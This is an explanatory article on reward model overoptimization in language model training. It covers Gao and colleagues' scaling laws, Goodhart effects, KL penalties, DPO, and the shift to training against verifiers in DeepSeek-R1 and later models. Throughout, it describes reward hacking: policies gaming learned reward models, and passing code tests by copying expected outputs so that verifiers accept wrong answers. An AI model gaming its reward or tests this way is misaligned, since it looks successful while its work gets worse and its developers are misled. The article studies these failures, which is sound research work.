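# Did AI labs solve reward model overoptimization, or avoid it by training against verifiers?

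## Reward models, verifiers and the claim in dispute

Reward model overoptimization can occur late in a language model's training, when developers train the model to raise a score that stands for the quality of its answers. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The failure became familiar when the score usually came from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would like. Since late 2024, developers have run much of this training on tasks such as maths problems and code, whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. One account of this change is that the labs fixed the problem by finding a better way to score answers. A competing account is that reward models are as fragile as before and the labs rely on them less.

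### How a score changes a language model

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models are usually trained. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, which gives it broad knowledge but doesn't train it to follow instructions. They then train it on example prompts with good responses. Reinforcement learning comes next, and it needs no example responses, only a way to score the ones the model writes.

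Researchers call the model under training the policy. In each step the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The answers are scored, and the training algorithm changes the network so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and those below it become less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and is made more likely by a large update, while each wrong answer is 0.25 below and is made less likely by a smaller one. If all eight answers earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

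The algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces a good answer and a bad one equally if they score the same.

### Where the score comes from

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses two prompts to show why developers need more than one kind of scorer. The first asks the model to explain opportunity cost in economics. Many replies would be acceptable, some clearer or more complete than others, and there is no answer key. The second asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, and the only correct answer is 77.

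For the economics prompt, developers use a reward model. They show people pairs of replies, record which reply each person prefers, and train a second neural network to score the preferred reply higher. In the standard formulation, the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will choose. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point gap means people should choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Only the gap matters, so a score of 4 means nothing alone. After training on enough comparisons, the network can score millions of replies that no person has read. Most papers call reinforcement learning against such a network "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF. "Preference training" is a plainer name that also covers the common case in which another AI model makes the comparisons instead of people.

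For the primes prompt, developers use a verifier, meaning any procedure that checks whether an output meets a stated condition. The policy writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program compares the contents of the box with the correct answer, 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a coding task, the program runs the policy's code against tests. Lambert was one of the researchers who named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

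*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers look for a match with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by testing code or checking a proof by computer. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. Similarly, a rubric judge is a language model that scores an output against a written list of criteria. A verifier can therefore contain a neural network, as a reward model does. The difference is that a reward model's score estimates which answer people would prefer, while a verifier's score indicates whether an answer meets a written condition.

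A developer can replace a preference score with a check without changing the rest of the training loop. Wang and colleagues write both kinds of training as a single objective whose reward term can be either one.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and distance from the start

Training raises a score called the proxy reward, a stand-in for the actual quality of the output, the gold reward. For a chat reply, the gold reward might be how useful the reply is to the person who asked, which nobody can measure for every answer in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing the proxy so much that the gold reward, after rising for a while, starts to fall as the proxy reward keeps climbing.

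Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy also scores well on new prompts, as measured by the proxy. As Lambert explains it, the policy has genuinely improved, but at the wrong thing.

Reward hacking is scoring highly without doing the intended task, as when a policy passes a program's tests by copying the expected outputs into the code. Where a verifier supplies the score, such an output is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that if a verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of answers it accepts is the share that are right plus the share that are wrong but accepted. Training optimizes only this total. For example, 60% of a policy's answers might pass at first, with 55% right and 5% wrong but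 accepted. After more training, 70% might pass, with 50% right and 20% wrong, so the reward has gone up although the policy has got worse.

Moya and colleagues treat that pattern, reward up and correctness down, as the signature of reward hacking. Many people use the term more loosely for any single output that cheats, which is different from overoptimization because overoptimization concerns a whole training run. A policy can cheat on one task in twenty while improving at the other nineteen. A run can also go past its best point without producing anything people would call cheating, if replies grow longer and more confident in tone because the reward model scores such replies higher.

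Developers who worry about overoptimization track how far the policy has moved from its starting point, usually with KL divergence. They sample answers from the policy, calculate how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under a reference policy (commonly the model before reinforcement learning), and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives some answer 10% of the time and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 nats.

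A KL penalty puts this distance into the training objective, which becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives the policy that maximises this objective. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e raised to the power of the answer's reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β at 1, if one answer scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A strong penalty limits how much a reward model's mistakes can change the policy, because an answer that the reference policy would almost never write needs an enormous score to become common. It limits useful changes in the same way. According to Lambert, the penalty was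 still the most popular way to control RLHF as of 2026.

### The claim in four parts

The sceptical account of recent training packs several statements into one, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that the labs moved most of their reinforcement learning compute to tasks with checkable answers is about budgets. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a version of it in December 2025, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which describes RLHF as a short stage that takes little compute, and RLVR as one that developers can run for far longer because its rewards are "non-gameable". Published training recipes, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 onward, offer only a partial test because, as Lambert points out, the developers of the most complex models have not released the full details of their training. A shift in spending also doesn't show why the labs made it. Karpathy's explanation is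 that RLVR gave a lot of capability per dollar, which could have persuaded a lab that had never worried about overoptimization. In this debate, "avoided" describes an effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

The preference training that remains is short and stays close to its starting point. The evidence for this would be the number of training steps, the size of the KL penalty, and any rule for when to stop. Lambert reports in the same lecture that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty when a verifier supplied the reward. If they keep the penalty for reward models but drop it for verifiers, they presumably trust the two differently. A short, restrained run with good results does not prove much about the reward model, since the run may have stopped well before the reward model would have failed.

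Learned rewards still fail when a policy optimizes hard against them. Of the four statements, this one bears most directly on whether anyone solved the original problem. It is also the hardest to judge from finished products, because developers who train lightly against a reward model will seldom see it break. Testing it requires optimizing against a current reward model much harder than a lab would in production, while measuring quality separately. Karpathy described the older experience in an August 2024 post, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, in which he called a reward model "just a vibe check" and said that RLHF cannot run for long before the policy learns to game it. Lambert's textbook says that RLHF "can never fully solve" overoptimization, since its reward signal is itself a learned model.

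Finally, exploitation reappeared with verifiers. Gupta and Joshi observe that a verifier is "not an oracle" but a program, and sometimes another model, with failures of its own. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that RLVR inherits its verifier's errors. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes reward hacking on checkable tasks as the old problem recurring. An earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which Gupta and Joshi cite, takes the opposing view that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Examples of cheating are enough to refute the word "eliminating", but showing that the old failure has returned in full would require runs in which the gold reward falls as the verifier's reward rises.

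If learned reward models had become robust to optimization, the labs would have avoided a problem that no longer existed. If learned reward models still fail under optimization pressure but verifiers don't, avoidance worked, at least for the tasks that verifiers cover. If both fail, the labs moved the problem to a new kind of scorer.

### What would count as a solution

Strictly, a solution would be a learned reward that survives long optimization. Developers would train a policy against a reward model with little or no KL penalty, for as long as they now train against verifiers, and fresh human judgments of the policy's answers would keep improving or level off without declining. That training can be long. Lambert notes that RLVR can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. A reward model that fails later than its predecessor is an improvement but not a solution. A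 KL penalty would not qualify either, because it limits how strongly the policy optimizes the reward without correcting the reward model's errors.

Whether labs had solved overoptimization or avoided it, the released model would behave well and the training curves would look healthy. Avoidance would show only if someone lengthened the preference training or weakened the penalty, and the answers then got worse as they did before.

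Many practitioners would object that this is the wrong standard, because the aim was a good language model, not a robust reward model. If a poor measure causes the trouble, they would say, the obvious repair is to replace it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the case well. It points out that a checking program uses very little compute and returns the same score every time, that a policy cannot raise its score through flattery, as it can with a learned scorer, and that developers know exactly what the program computes and so can reason about where training is heading. It recommends making the task verifiable wherever possible. Lambert likewise judges verifiable rewards "much less prone to overoptimization" than reward models. This seems plainly right for the primes prompt, where the proxy (a box containing 77) and the gold reward (a correct sum)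 are almost the same, which leaves a policy little to exploit.

The objection is weaker for tasks less like that example. *What Broke & Why* concedes that verifiable rewards need a verifiable task and that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not one. For the explanation of opportunity cost, a developer can keep the reward model or write down conditions that a good explanation must meet, but those conditions, too, may not capture what the reader needed. A lab that focuses on problems with answer keys has found a better reward for those problems but has not improved the reward for the others.

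Programming falls between the two prompts, and much of the disagreement is about it. Tests are programs that return definite results, but *The Verification Horizon*, by the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), argues that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent" and that tests, rubrics and reward models are all proxies for what the user wanted. It also argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy grows more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. If this is right, neither reward models nor test suites can meet the strict standard, and the useful comparison is how much optimization pressure each can take before it needs replacing, and how easily developers can tell when it does.

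## How optimizing a reward model too far lowers quality

Testing whether a learned reward still tracks quality under hard optimization requires a separate measure of quality. Human judges are the obvious choice, but a study needs their verdicts at many points in many runs, and neighbouring points differ so little that each one needs many verdicts. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a second, larger reward model in place of the humans. Most later studies of overoptimization copy their design and share its weaknesses.

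### A large reward model in place of people

As the stand-in, Gao and colleagues used the reward model of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. This reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they treated its scores as the gold reward. A policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for checking, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against a proxy alone and used the gold model only to grade the results.

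They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. The policy doesn't change, and a larger n means stronger optimization. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy's network in small steps.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The researchers set the average gold score of the unoptimized policy's answers at zero, so this answer was worse than average. Out of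 30,000 answers, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from n. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Two formulas fitted the results:

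- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α mostly sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it gives the curve an infinite slope. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

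For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero, and the gold reward peaks, when d = exp(α/β − 1). The height of the peak is β times that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.36. A smaller β makes the decline set in later:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, β = 0.5 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
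|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 148 | 12.2 | −3.05 | 0 |

Cutting β by a fifth moves the peak in gold reward from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20, but raises the peak reward by only about a third. In both cases, gold reward then falls, and under this formula it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients. Beyond that point, the optimized policy is worse than the initial one.

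These distances are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning uses roughly ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n for a curve of the same shape. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two different methods have optimized. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

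### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues explained their curves with David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which divides the law into four effects.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus random error, with equal variance in each. An answer that scores two points above average will then be, on average, only one point better, because the other point is error. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but if the error is independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, quality never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the downturn.

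Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so even when extra length no longer helps. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

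In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted laws might not hold for models that could. The warning matters more now than in 2022 because policies have become far more capable.

### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Quality therefore peaked later and higher with larger proxies, as the right-hand column of the table shows. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not.

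The size of the policy seemed to matter much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. If this held generally, stronger policies would be no better at exploiting a given reward model, but the evidence is thin. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the result rests on two policy sizes, and cites other experiments in which more capable agents reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones.

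Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found that policy size matters, at least for one type of reward model. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Under the judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies simply did better.

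Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, so that it is trained on the kind of answer it now scores. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that k rounds of retraining would add β d log k to the gold reward if the coefficients stayed the same and each round added an equal share of the distance d. The peak would then be k times further out and k times higher. They expected this result to fail for large k.

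*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with a policy of about 400 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. With the first reward model, the gold score dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats of divergence. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, but most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every setup tested. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from its original state each round. Policies that carried on from the previous round, which is closer to what the formula assumes, often never recovered from earlier overoptimization, although shorter rounds might have prevented it.

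### A KL penalty worked like stopping early

Gao and colleagues did nearly all of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. In a separate set, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, and the gold reward levelled off earlier. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same as without a penalty. The proxy reward was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores without improving the answers.

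A developer who wanted the best policy could therefore have done equally well by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the penalty and early stopping as explicit and implicit versions of the same restraint, and suggests that it may not matter much which one developers use as long as they use one. If the result holds generally, a short run and a strongly penalized run both end at a point on a curve that the reward model has already fixed.

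People often cite this finding without the caveat that Gao and colleagues attached. They had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. For reasons the researchers could not explain, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

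A replication on open models found a similar result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human annotators typically disagree about that often. With a single reward model, a KL penalty kept the gold reward from falling only when it was strong enough to lower performance considerably. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, and gave each answer either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus an amount that grew with their disagreement. Combined with a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong, this prevented the decline over 3,000 training steps without notably lowering performance. Without any KL penalty, the five models reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

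*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, in theory, whether a KL penalty protects quality depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10 points, yet its KL divergence is less than 0.01 nats. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not very rare, a policy can gain unlimited reward this way while its answers get no better and its KL divergence stays close to zero. If errors are light-tailed and also unrelated to quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

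Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that they looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, so the worst case appears unlikely for reward models like these. The optimistic case doesn't describe them either, since gold rewards do fall in experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of quality. They note that a bounded reward rules out the worst case. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 is bounded, though it can still accept wrong answers.

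### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, relative to a reference policy, and the rejected one less likely. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty converts rewards into probabilities. DPO inverts this formula to get an implied reward for every answer from the policy's probabilities.

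Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods to train policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and varied the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference model across seven strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat the ones in the dataset, and this win rate served as the gold reward. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better.

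Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the experiment is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to how loosely a set of comparisons constrains the policy. If a prompt has three possible answers, a dataset might contain only two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its output evenly between those two answers fits the data as well as possible, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third answer, which was never compared with anything. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the training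 objective doesn't stop the policy from giving the others high probability. Correcting for DPO's known sensitivity to answer length changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline.

### How far a given amount of preference data goes

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model but found no simple law for its effect. In September 2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposed a law that covers both the number of comparisons and how far the policy moves from its starting point. They ask how far developers should let a policy move, given the number of comparisons.

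Their theory treats optimization as picking the best of n random answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best answer lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and picking it uses about log n nats of KL divergence. A policy limited to K nats can therefore gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain to roughly √(2 log M), because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. (The full formula also accounts for the share of answers relevant to any one prompt.) Together, these limits mean the gain grows like the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels are noisy.

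In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They tested the part of the law that concerns data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in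 M. The results were similar when they reweighted the sampled answers by proxy score, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Growth proportional to log M was much harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from √(log M), and with noisy labels it fitted very slightly better. For the larger proxies, tested with clean labels, √(log M) fitted better. The exact exponent is less certain than the broader finding that returns to preference data diminish severely. By the square-root formula, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, should raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

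The experiment used neither reinforcement learning nor human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues name both as next steps. Best-of-8,192 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, while Wolf and colleagues' policies reached hundreds. Because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use KL divergence so differently, developers cannot yet use this law to set a KL limit for reinforcement learning.

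### The gold reward is a model too

All these experiments measured quality with a neural network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. People may choose an answer that only appears to be what they asked for. They also suspected that their results might not transfer to real preferences, because reward models tend to resemble one another. If a proxy and its gold model share a blind spot, both will score an answer that exploits it highly, and measured quality will start to fall later than it would if a person judged the answers.

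Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment shows how this can happen. Their gold model, trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher, agreed with the votes 79% of the time on stories written by people. In one run that it rated highly, 94% of the policy's stories at the peak began with the same line. A different language model compared the best policies trained by the two types of judge and agreed with the gold model in 42 of 80 cases, barely better than chance.

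Reward models are commonly chosen for their accuracy on a fixed test, but the same experiment suggests that this accuracy does not show how reliable a judge will remain once a policy starts changing its answers in response. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, judges that gave only a verdict trained policies with a higher peak gold reward. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%.

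According to Lambert, Anthropic checked for overoptimization by splitting its human preference data in half and training a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then optimized the policy against one model and scored it with both. Any gain that comes from quirks in the first model's data should not appear in the second model's score. The check would still miss errors common to both halves, such as a general human preference for long answers.

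By current standards, most of the published experiments also used small models and short answers. Apart from Anthropic's, no policy in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens and Aouad and colleagues at 1,024, so the measured curves describe single short replies, not the long chains of reasoning or multi-step programming tasks that labs now spend much of their reinforcement learning on.

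## How the reward moved from preferences to checkable answers

Developers first used verifiers on a large scale to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The best-documented early run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings, rewards and cost. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual training on example responses, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the policy's exploration.

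### One step of the R1-Zero run

At each step, the policy received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, or 512 in all. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The prompt required the policy to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another.

A program then gave each answer an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weight. The format reward depended only on the tags. The accuracy reward came from matching answers in maths and from running test cases in programming. The science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

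The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each answer's reward r into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all 16 answers to the same question. Suppose all 16 answers use the tags correctly, so that the format reward cancels out. If four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the largest advantage to a right answer on a question that the policy usually gets wrong. It also makes the size of the reward irrelevant, since a reward of 10 for a right answer instead of 1 would leave every advantage unchanged.

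GRPO then multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Training increases the sum of these products, which makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Clipping caps the ratio to limit how much a single batch can change the policy. DeepSeek also added a KL penalty with a β of 0.001.

PPO, the older algorithm, also trains a second network to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves memory and computation by omitting it. DeepSeek adds that such predictions are unreliable for long reasoning, because the policy may later reverse what it wrote at the start.

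### 10,400 steps without a learned reward

DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. After step 8,200, it doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited how fast the policy moved but not how far it could get from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had found that distance from a fixed starting point largely determines when a reward model's scores stop tracking quality. DeepSeek could let that distance grow because it expected its verifier to stay reliable.

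The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the training of the base model.

DeepSeek says it used verifiers instead of a neural reward model on reasoning tasks for two reasons. It had observed that policies hack neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to keep up, as in the iterated runs of Wolf and colleagues, would also take substantial computing power and complicate training.

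The same report describes reinforcement learning at scale as an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, and DeepSeek hoped that someone would build a robust reward model. For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, the company used preference rewards only in the last 400 training steps.

### From Tülu 3 to the models of 2026

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used verifiers for maths problems and for instructions that a program can check. Lambert recalls in his textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that the team first planned to call the method "RL with ground truth rewards". They changed the name because code and precise instructions can have many correct answers, which a program can check without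 a stored reference answer.

Lambert traces the idea of rewarding models for reaching known answers to work from 2022 and 2023, and says those earlier methods either did not scale or improved maths or code but weakened general ability. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully at scale. Lambert lists 26 technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, a few of which relied on imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

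The order of the training stages changed too. The Tülu 3 team applied verifiable rewards last, as a supplement to preference training. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the reverse order, with reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (those that take many actions with tools), and last in a general stage for "human-style alignment". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialist models for areas such as maths, coding, agentic work and instruction following. DeepSeek trained each with GRPO and rewards tailored to its area, then taught a single model to imitate them all.

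These recipes show that verifiable tasks became central to reinforcement learning, though Lambert says that reasoning models still use a large amount of preference training.

### What the published compute figures show

None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has published what share of its reinforcement learning compute goes to training against verifiers rather than reward models. The claim that most of it moved to verifiers therefore rests on smaller developers' accounts and on inferences about the larger labs.

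The most complete account covers Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report 1.12 million GPU hours for the final training of the 32-billion-parameter base model, including training on examples of reasoning. The reasoning version then took 96,561 more GPU hours for preference training with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Generating answers for the verifiers to score used 87% of the energy in these two stages. For the version without long reasoning, the later stages took 7,128 GPU hours, but RLVR still used about three-quarters of their energy.

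Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU hours for the whole Olmo 3 project, 82% of them for experiments, failed runs and tuning rather than final runs. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 1.4 million hours, or 17% of the total, and training with verifiable rewards clearly used most of those hours.

These figures are limited evidence for two reasons. First, GPU hours depend heavily on answer length, and Olmo 3's reasoning answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, against a few hundred for an ordinary chat reply. A lab could make as many updates against reward models as it did in 2023 while using most of its reinforcement learning compute on verifiable tasks. Second, the RLVR label is broad. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists general chat among the subjects of one set of RLVR experiments, alongside maths, code and precise instructions.

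Other developers' figures vary widely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a 40-step reinforcement learning run took 763 of the roughly 53,000 GPU hours used for the released version of a model for Indian languages. Cursor, which sells a code editor and trains its own coding models on top of other companies' base models, is at the other extreme. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, relays Cursor's disclosure that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. According to Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5. That share probably includes more than reinforcement learning, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes further pretraining on a large body of code before the reinforcement learning.

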